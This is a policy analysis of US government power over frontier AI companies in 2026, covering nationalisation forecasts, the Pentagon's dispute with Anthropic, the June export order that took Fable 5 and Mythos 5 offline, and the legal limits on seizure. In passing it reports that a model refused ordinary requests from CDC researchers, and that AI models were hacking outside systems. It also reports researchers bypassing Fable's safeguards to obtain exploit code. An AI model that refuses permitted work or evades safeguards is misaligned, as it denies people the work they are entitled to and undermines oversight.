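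- A foreign shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough, a large loophole in the controls on computing abroad, or evidence that a rival has joined frontier models to its military or intelligence systems in a way that threatens the American lead.

The first has partly happened. In 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. Military dependence may be growing too, since the NSA was reportedly using Mythos by early June to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A late discovery is quite plausible, because the companies understand their models better than regulators do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that governments may therefore be unprepared for dramatic breakthroughs.

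Triolo's triggers closely resemble the events that Aschenbrenner expects to produce a merged project. Both men think that a dangerous model or a shock from China could transform American policy. They disagree about what Washington would do next, and no event by the middle of 2026 had been severe enough to show who was right. Triolo thinks outright nationalisation becomes a serious option if the three stages fail to satisfy the government, or if a crisis or a sudden leap in AI ability changes the politics. He sees an early sign of contingency planning in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence.

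He expects government control to grow more through improvised responses to individual crises than through legislation, because each dispute exposes a gap in authority that officials then want to fill. He also warns that the more discretion Washington has over American models, the more attractive Chinese open-weight models become to foreign customers who cannot risk losing access overnight.

### The comparison with electricity

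Many technologies of great military importance have never come under special state control, yet the argument so far depends on the assumption that they eventually must. Electricity spread quickly, gave its users an enormous advantage over everyone else and became essential to armies and to the factories that make tanks and missiles. The United States never created a Manhattan Project for it, and most of the industry is still private. Engines, steel, explosives and computing followed much the same course, and the armed forces buy them, often as one customer among many.

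Much of the supply chain for the B-21 bomber and the Columbia-class submarine, whose blueprints Aschenbrenner compares to the secrets of AGI, is private and fairly open. Governments could leave such industries alone because they needed secrecy only near the end of production. A rival with abundant electricity and good jet engines still could not build a B-2 bomber without its blueprints and the engineers who understand them. The Pentagon can therefore buy ordinary inputs on the open market and guard the last few steps. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees so much of their supply chain.

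The record outside the United States is more mixed. Britain nationalised its electricity industry in 1948 and the engine maker Rolls-Royce in 1971, after the company went bankrupt. Neither takeover was meant to keep a secret. The Rolls-Royce case suggests that a government may rescue a failing supplier that its air force needs, which is closer to Schneier and Sanders's route to public ownership than to Aschenbrenner's.

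Whether AI is like electricity depends partly on how much work a model needs before it is useful to an army. Some of Aschenbrenner's own figures from 2024 suggest it needs a lot. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, but with the tools of a coding agent called Devin it solved between 14% and 23%. If most of the military value comes from such additions and from classified data, the government can protect those and buy the model as it buys electricity. The defence market already works somewhat like this. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes contractors with security clearances who act as intermediaries between AI companies and government agencies, building the systems the agencies use.

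People who prefer the nuclear comparison reply that electricity has no equivalent of uranium enrichment, the difficult step that a government can watch and deny to its enemies. Frontier AI may have such a step, because training requires advanced chips and enormous data centres. Spies can also steal a finished model, which they cannot do with a power grid.

Mythos makes this reply stronger than it was in 2024. Although Mythos is a general-purpose model, its developer considered it too dangerous to sell to everyone, and an intelligence agency reportedly found a use for it within months. It is much closer to a finished weapon than GPT-4 was, although an intelligence agency still has to supply its own targets and access. The SWE-bench figures are now a poor guide to what models can do.

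The nuclear comparison has weaknesses. Model weights can spread around the world within hours, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* points out, but nuclear capability cannot. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to take two models offline everywhere. Days later the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model not far behind the best. The Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026) treats this coincidence as a warning. A government that seized a leading company might not control the capability for long.

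How long a government could keep an advantage from seizing AI depends on how far followers trail the leaders. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two or three months, well below Epoch AI's average of seven, and describes models as quickly becoming commodities. If progress were steady, either gap would make AI look more like electricity, a widely available technology, but even three months could matter in an intelligence explosion.

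If advanced chips are a bottleneck, governments have a reason to control their sale, but that doesn't require taking over the companies that make them. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 without owning Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. He says people use his chips for video games and medical imaging, and that he would recommend them to his family but would not recommend an atomic bomb. Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips, but Triolo thinks he has identified a real danger, that talk of AI as a bomb could persuade the American and Chinese governments to treat it as one.

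The cost of matching the best model would help to show how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons. If it rises so high that only two or three organisations can pay it, and everyone else falls further behind, the resemblance will be stronger, and a government could control AI by controlling the hardware. If capable models keep getting cheaper and open-weight versions keep following within months, a government will have little left to monopolise.

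When an armed force stops getting AI from one company, it may be able to switch to another company's model in a few weeks with little loss. In that case the AI was something like electricity, but it was much closer to a weapon if no other company can do the job.

The evidence as of late 2026 suggests that electricity is the better comparison for most of what AI does, but a poor one for hacking. If so, governments would probably control a few capabilities tightly rather than own the whole industry.

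### The free-market objection

Adam Thierer of R Street begins with the harm state control would do. The best historical example in his June 2026 essay is the airline industry. The economist Alfred Kahn argued in 1971 that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with the interests of existing companies. In the late 1970s President Carter put him in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. Kahn found the agency so captured by the airlines that he thought abolishing it was the only remedy, and he helped dismantle it.

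Thierer also cites the recent case of U.S. Steel, in which the Trump administration holds a special "golden share". The administration used its influence to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Officials with similar power over an AI company, he argues, could press it to change what its models tell people. He points to the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and a comedian's jokes about the president.

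The airlines and broadcasters in these examples were private companies that Washington had leverage over through licences, so Thierer's evidence counts against soft nationalisation at least as much as against ownership. An agency that decided who could train a frontier model might well protect the companies already doing so, just as the Civil Aeronautics Board protected established airlines. The general rules and broad taxes that Thierer prefers would carry less of this risk, because officials would not choose which companies to apply them to.

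His claim that state control slows innovation is persuasive for products with many possible uses, where nobody knows in advance what customers will want, but less so for a single, well-defined goal with one customer. The Manhattan Project built a bomb in about three years, and the internet grew out of Pentagon-funded research. A government might therefore be bad at running a consumer AI business and still be able to build a particular military system.

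Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) apply the objection more consistently in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. They want Congress to reject federal stakes in AI companies and to stop agencies from using procurement, export controls or informal pressure to favour particular ones. They argue that a government with shares in an AI company would be regulating a market in which it had money at stake. After the rescue of General Motors in 2009, politicians lobbied the company over which dealerships and factories to close, even though the Treasury meant to sell its shares as soon as it could. Huddleston and DeHaven would rely on transparent, voluntary frameworks for safety and security.

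Neither essay explains how a government in such a modest role would stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing model weights. The risk of theft is Aschenbrenner's main reason for wanting the state involved, and a company cannot solve it by competing harder. Mandatory security standards might solve it without giving officials a say in anything else.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that AI companies could accept small public shareholdings as political protection, since giving up a few per cent of the company may do them less harm than an antitrust case or a public backlash. He would put the shares in a separate public fund with few or no votes, away from the agencies that regulate AI or buy it. This would share profits without giving officials control, but maintaining it would take unusual restraint, and the U.S. Steel episode suggests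 that the present administration uses the influence it has.

### What would prove each forecast wrong

The forecast of control without ownership would fail if Washington bought a leading developer, or merged several, before seriously trying the lighter tools it still had. A takeover after those tools had failed would not refute the forecast, because Triolo allows for one, as do Cheng and Katzke. This makes the forecast rather hard to disprove with a takeover, so a more informative test is whether the state takes less control than predicted. Triolo expects the pressures to converge in the late 2020s. If companies are then selling models with recognised military uses and still make the final decision on who gets them, he will have overestimated the state's control.

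The forecast that the government will remain a customer and regulator would be wrong if officials gained a lasting power to decide what a particular company may train or release. The order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 already goes beyond the usual role of a customer, but one temporary restriction is not a lasting power. Even a lasting power would not refute Thierer's argument against state control, since he might see it as confirming his fears. To refute his argument, a company under close government direction would have to keep pace with private rivals through several generations of models.

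## What the US government did to AI companies in 2026

In 2026 the US government pushed one leading AI company out of military work, forced two of its models off the market for 18 days, and asked several developers to pause a line of research. But President Trump also signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models, and he praised the industry for policing itself. Selective use of this record can support very different forecasts.

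### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had worked with the US military since June 2024 and was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon used its Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The contracts had never covered mass surveillance of people inside the United States or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted that it would buy AI only from companies that accepted "any lawful use".

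Anthropic's chief executive explained his refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He thought current models were too unreliable to run weapons alone. He also objected that requiring surveillance to be "lawful" was not enough, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. Defence officials thought a supplier was interfering with the military's chain of command, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks* (2026). By Anthropic's account, the two exceptions had not affected any mission, so the dispute was mostly over who got to decide how the military could use the models.

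The dispute came to a head in less than two weeks:

- On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise, according to the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, Hegseth would invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel Anthropic to supply its technology on those terms. The Pentagon also threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", which no American company had publicly been called before.
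- On 26 February Amodei refused. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.
- On 27 February the deadline passed at 5:01 p.m. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and wrote that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company, as Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) recounts. He allowed six months for a handover to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).
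- On 4 March Anthropic received the formal letter, and the Pentagon confirmed the designation publicly the next day, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. According to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and contractors could keep using Claude for everything else. The difference mattered greatly to Anthropic because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host its models and sell to the Pentagon, so a ban on "any commercial activity" might have left it without enough computing power to operate. Anthropic had argued from the first day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that Hegseth had no authority to impose the broader version.

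The Pentagon did not carry out its DPA threat, which would have forced Anthropic into a contract. Instead, it used the designation to exclude Anthropic, leaving the company's restrictions intact, and announced a deal with OpenAI the same day. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of state control over an AI company's decisions than it first appears, and better evidence that a company can lose a lot by refusing this administration.

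Administration officials disagreed about whether the dispute with Anthropic was over. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had "gotten religion" and settled its differences with the government. A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk still applied. One court struck down one version of the designation in August and another court upheld a second version in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government was still defending the designation in November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

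### An order that disclaimed licensing

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Most of it concerns the defence of government computers against AI-assisted hacking, but its third section sets up a way for officials to see new models early. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays out the steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and electronic spying agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
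2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to any other trusted partner.
4. The developer and the government may then choose those partners together, with a view to protecting critical infrastructure.

Developers can decline at every step, and Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The order also covers only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous because it could design pathogens or run its own AI research.

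That clause means only that this section of the order creates no licensing power. Officials can still use powers they have under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

### The June shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups helped test Fable's safeguards.

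Amazon researchers then reportedly found a way round those safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. About a day later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees.

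Anthropic switched both models off for everyone after receiving Lutnick's letter, although the letter did not order a worldwide shutdown. The company did this because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

It is hard to tell whether the danger justified the order. The letter gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later ran the same tasks on eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, foreign hackers already had everything the order withheld from them. Anthropic is an interested party, though, and the government has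 not published its evidence. Rasser notes that nobody knows whether a third party had checked Amazon's claims.

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it removed all remaining controls. Users regained access to both models on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

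In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised officials expanded access to its most capable models before release, significant computing power for government testing and research, and advance copies of its reports on how attackers use AI. It did not describe these promises as a condition for getting its models back, and some extended two years of earlier cooperation. Still, the government seems to have had better access to Anthropic at the end of June than before, and it kept that access after the order ended.

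Some people see the June order as retaliation for the Pentagon dispute, during which Michael had publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". But the Commerce Department and the Pentagon were pursuing separate complaints, and by September Lutnick was on good terms with the company. Rasser, who doesn't rely on the retaliation theory, complains that officials had no trusted way to test a claim about a model and few options between ignoring the claim and shutting the model down. He wants Congress to create a review agency with lighter emergency powers.

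Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by August the White House and the companies were working in secret on further safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

### The talk of public shareholdings

That same June, Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders came close to agreeing that the public should have a stake in AI companies. Sanders proposed a sovereign wealth fund that would hold 50% of each big AI company, give the public a say in how the technology develops and share out some of the profits. A few days later, the news site NOTUS reported that senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies, including with OpenAI's Sam Altman, about voluntarily giving up shares. The returns might pay for public programmes or dividends to households. Trump said the idea "almost becomes a partnership with the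 American public" and that he had been considering government investment in AI companies for over a year, according to a Reuters column by Mike Dolan.

Sanders's plan would give the government far more control than a small donated stake would. Trump nevertheless said the two men were not far apart "where economics are concerned". He had a financial reason to be keen on government stakes in companies. His administration took 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $10 billion in August 2025, and the stake was worth about $50 billion by June 2026. He told Fortune he should have asked for more.

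By late September the leading companies were still seeking money from private investors. OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. At those valuations, a half stake in both companies would be worth about $1.7 trillion. The government would need either an appropriation of that size to buy the shares or a way to make the companies hand them over.

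### The accord and the threat behind it

On 29 September Trump brought technology executives to the White House to sign a one-page "Accord on Super Intelligence". The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The signing followed a run of alarming safety failures, some involving AI models hacking outside systems. Trump called the document "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called it "a start".

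The companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team to make sure those controls work, an external auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the rest. Those responsible for each layer would report to the company rather than to the state. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the accord says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". The law firm compares the accord to the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023.

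Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The new wording doesn't mean that officials believe AI has far surpassed people. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. Michael is one of its four leaders. The others are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees agencies including the NSA.

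Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days, until the start of August, to design the framework for early access to models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that they had still not released it in mid-October. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, or whether it prevented companies from sharing those models with other governments. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That may prove right, but it is hard to judge without seeing the framework.

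In October, Emil Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. The Fable shutdown in June made this threat more credible, because it had shown every developer with foreign customers or foreign staff what an export control order could do.

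### After the midterm elections

In the November elections, in which AI was a prominent issue, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, too few seats to override a presidential veto on their own. Representative Lori Trahan began reworking the FRONTIER Act, an AI safety bill, to require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that risk a catastrophe.

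When Amodei's company lost Fable in June, it said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei went further and proposed letting government block risky training too. His plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed it as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to suit themselves. Sacks may be right about the motive, but Amodei was asking Congress to write more federal power into law even though his company had suffered most from that power in 2026.

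Trump also intervened in the management of Nvidia that month. Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive on 12 November, during a scandal over his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump, who had no formal vote in the matter, and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to change their minds, and Huang was chief executive again 11 days after he resigned.

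The last major episode began in secret in the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google started telling officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the administration asked them to pause that work, partly because it feared China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company agreed. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

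VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He likens this to a secret regulatory regime.

On 3 December the accord's signatories met officials to set deadlines. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each would also "aim" to have its board committee review compliance by then, CNA (2026) reported. In the first week of December, the White House was publicising self-regulation while its intelligence agencies were reportedly holding back models.

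### Which acts gave the government control

| Act | Who made the decision | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation, February–March | The Pentagon chose its suppliers; Anthropic kept its restrictions | One version upheld; Anthropic seeking a rehearing |
| DPA threat, February | Nobody; the Pentagon did not carry it out | Unused against Anthropic |
| Early access to models, from June | Developers, on paper | Framework still unpublished in mid-October |
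| Licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Commerce Department | Lifted after 18 days |
| Public shareholdings, June | Nobody; preliminary talks | No sign of a stake in Anthropic or OpenAI |
| White House accord, September | Companies | First deadlines at the end of December |
| Pause on cryptography research | Companies, at the government's request | Unclear whether all complied |
| Rejection of unreleased models | Government, if the report is right | Secret |

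The June licence was the only action that certainly took a decision away from an AI company. For 18 days, Commerce decided who could use two commercial models, and the licence terms applied even to the staff who had built them. The designation reduced the number of customers Anthropic could serve but did not change what it was willing to sell.

If VandeHei is right about the rejected models, the rejections matter more than anything else in the table, because they would amount to a continuing veto over releases. He names no model, date or legal authority. "Rejected" could mean that officials forbade a release, or that they raised a concern and the company chose to wait. His claim is consistent with Michael's threat and with the NSA's role under the June order. It would be much stronger if a company confirmed that it had wanted to release a model and could not.

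The early-access scheme, the accord and the cryptography request were all formally voluntary. How voluntary such arrangements are in practice depends on what happens to companies that refuse. Anthropic refused a government request in February and soon lost its federal business. But that is a single case, and Anthropic was already unpopular with the administration, so it doesn't show that Google would have been treated the same way.

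The administration often did less than it first announced. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity became a limit on Pentagon contract work, and Commerce dropped its licence requirement in under three weeks. These retreats changed the companies' behaviour less than one might expect, because a threat can work without being carried out. But they are evidence that officials were not following a plan. In September, two senior officials contradicted each other about whether the government was still at odds with one of the leading developers, which a government preparing to run frontier AI would presumably know.

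### How the forecasts compare with events

Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. That deadline has not passed, and some of what he expected to happen first has happened. AI has frightened the intelligence agencies, and fear of Chinese theft was one of the reasons for the request to pause. The request also resembles Vannevar Bush's block on uranium publications in 1940, well before the Army took over the atomic bomb project.

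But the merger at the centre of his forecast has not happened. The accord closely resembles the 2023 commitments he used as a precedent, but it leaves six separate companies, each with its own auditor and board. Nobody has moved the leading researchers to a single secure site or pooled the companies' chips, and investors are still funding the work. For a merger by the end of 2028, Washington would have to turn this arrangement into a joint project in about two years. The atomic precedent suggests that this is possible in a war, but the events of 2026 give little reason to expect it without a much worse shock.

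Cheng and Katzke's forecast of soft nationalisation was more accurate. In 2026 the government tried several of the measures they had listed. It examined models before release, restricted who could buy them, asked for limits on research and pressed a board over its choice of chief executive. Cheng and Katzke were less accurate in expecting the government to choose the least disruptive measures that would meet its concerns. In June it cut off a product with hundreds of millions of users over a finding that Anthropic considered minor. Paul Triolo's expectation that control would grow through improvised responses to crises describes that episode better, though he deserves less credit because he was writing in June 2026, when much of the improvising was already visible.

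The stricter version of the forecast, in which officials gain the final say over what companies train, whom they sell to and when they release a model, was much less accurate. Officials had a say over customers for 18 days, and they may have one over releases if the secret rejections are real. Nothing in the record shows them deciding what a company may train, and in November Amodei was asking Congress to create that power because he thought the country lacked it.

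The accord, the disclaimer in the June order and the end of the export controls still support the forecast that Washington would remain a customer and a regulator. That forecast is wrong if officials have gained a lasting power to stop particular models. As of December 2026, the main evidence that they have gained this power is one journalist's account of a programme the government has not acknowledged.

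## Whether Washington could seize an AI company and keep it working

Washington put heavy pressure on AI companies in 2026 but never took possession of one. Federal law gives a president strong powers over what private companies sell and to whom, but almost no power to take the companies themselves. Even a lawful seizure might leave the government with much less than it paid for, because much of an AI company's value depends on employees who can quit.

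### The powers a president already has

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets a president put government orders first, for example at a privately owned data centre, but it no longer lets the president take property. The original 1950 law included a power to requisition, but Congress let it expire in 1953, along with powers over wages, prices and labour disputes, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

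It is less clear whether the government could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to change a product. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the DPA in February, he wanted Claude without two restrictions on its use. These were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, so he was arguably demanding an existing product on different terms. A model retrained to stop refusing certain requests would be a new product. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier company, points out that the government's power to compel new products is uncertain even for ventilators and masks. Officials could not even specify precisely what they wanted from a language model.

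As of early December 2026, most DPA powers are days from expiring. A defence law passed in December 2025 extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The stopgap spending law signed in September then extended them for as long as it runs (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division A*), which is until 11 December at the latest. On 3 December the Senate's majority leader took a procedural step towards a single bill combining new stopgap funding with the annual defence bill. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) describes the talks. Another extension is likely, because both kinds of bill have carried DPA extensions before and Congress has renewed the law at least 53 times, but the DPA did lapse briefly in late 2025. A separate bill would renew it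 for five years.

The government has used the DPA on AI only once, for the reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 order. It more often uses the act for medical supplies, minerals and weapons. In June 2026 President Trump invoked it to let munitions makers work together on shortages, as CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

Export controls have had more effect on AI companies. They let the Commerce Department decide which foreigners may receive American technology, and in June officials used them to impose a licence requirement that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce relied on a 2018 statute and on its "deemed export" rules, which treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Rasser considers this a weak legal basis. When a foreigner types a question into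 a model running on an American server, the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond what any statute allowed. Commerce removed the last of the controls a week later, leaving little for a court to block.

If courts accept the government's reading, export controls could deprive a company of its foreign customers and much of its staff, but they would not give officials the model. Supply-chain exclusion is even further from a seizure, since it lets the Pentagon refuse a company's products and make contractors remove them from Pentagon work.

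Secrecy orders are the weakest of these tools against an AI company. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and the inventor can claim compensation. In 1978 they imposed such an order on George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist who had designed a cipher device, but backed down after protests. AI companies mostly protect weights and training methods as trade secrets, so there is often no patent application to suppress. The executive branch's classification rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which excludes a company's privately funded research unless a contract brings it in. No secrecy order on a frontier model is publicly known, though such an order might not become public. These legal limits may help explain why the administration asked companies to pause their cryptography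 research instead of ordering them to.

### Why Truman had to give back the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the troops, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Little changed inside the mills, and the companies' own presidents stayed on as managers for the United States. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

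Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and neither authorised Truman's. Congress had considered a seizure power for labour disputes in 1947 and rejected it. Two statutes, including the DPA with its original requisition power, allowed some takings, but Truman had not met their conditions. His lawyers complained that the DPA procedure was too slow for the crisis. His authority abroad as commander-in-chief did not entitle him to run domestic factories.

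Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by what Congress had said about them:

- If Congress has authorised the action, openly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest, and a challenger has to show that the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the law is uncertain, and the answer may depend on events more than on legal theory.
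- If the action goes against what Congress has said or implied, the president can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives to him and not to Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure here.

If a president sent marshals to seize OpenAI tomorrow without a new law authorizing it, OpenAI would have the better legal argument. The president's lawyers would say that Congress has been silent on who should control frontier AI, and that superintelligence is a graver emergency than a steel shortage. OpenAI's lawyers would reply that Congress once gave presidents a requisition power for national defence and let it lapse, and that it has since written detailed laws for dealing with unwilling suppliers that stop short of taking them over. Truman lost the steel seizure case even though he faced a real war and an imminent strike. Today's justices might take a broader view of presidential power, but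 they would have to get around a precedent with very similar facts.

If Congress passed a statute modelled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the president would be in Jackson's strongest position, and the owners could argue only about compensation and about rights that also bind Congress, such as free speech and due process. A president might also claim that an existing law, probably the DPA, implicitly authorised the seizure. That seems the most likely route in practice, and the 1953 lapse is the main obstacle to it.

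According to jhallard, these details matter less than a sufficiently motivated government's ability to change the rules. This argument is convincing for Congress, which can act within days when it is frightened, but less so for a president acting alone.

Even an illegal seizure could be useful to the government. Truman held the steel mills for eight weeks and returned them in working order. If officials held an AI company's weights for that long, they could copy, study and use them. A court could order the government to delete its copies, but officials would keep what they had learned.

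### The 2026 cases

Anthropic relied on *Youngstown* in its dispute with the Pentagon to argue that Trump had no authority to tell every federal agency to stop using its products. It was the only claim the company lost outright in California. Judge Rita Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated 27 August, that Anthropic had cited procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his own constitutional powers. The ruling has little bearing on seizure, because a government is in a much stronger position when it decides what not to buy than when it takes something it does not own.

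Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of the rest. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. The entire official rationale was a four-page memo, prepared one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo, emailed Anthropic the day after the designation became final to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin also counted Hegseth's DPA threat against the government because of the contradiction Amodei had pointed out in February. Threatening a company with several powers at once may therefore weaken the government's case for using any of them.

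A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon and upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The two courts applied different statutes. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, while the law in the D.C. case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The majority thought that the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit military operations even if the company could not alter the model afterwards. It agreed that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before an exclusion, but held that this had done no harm.

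According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had discussed what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that the law requires malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

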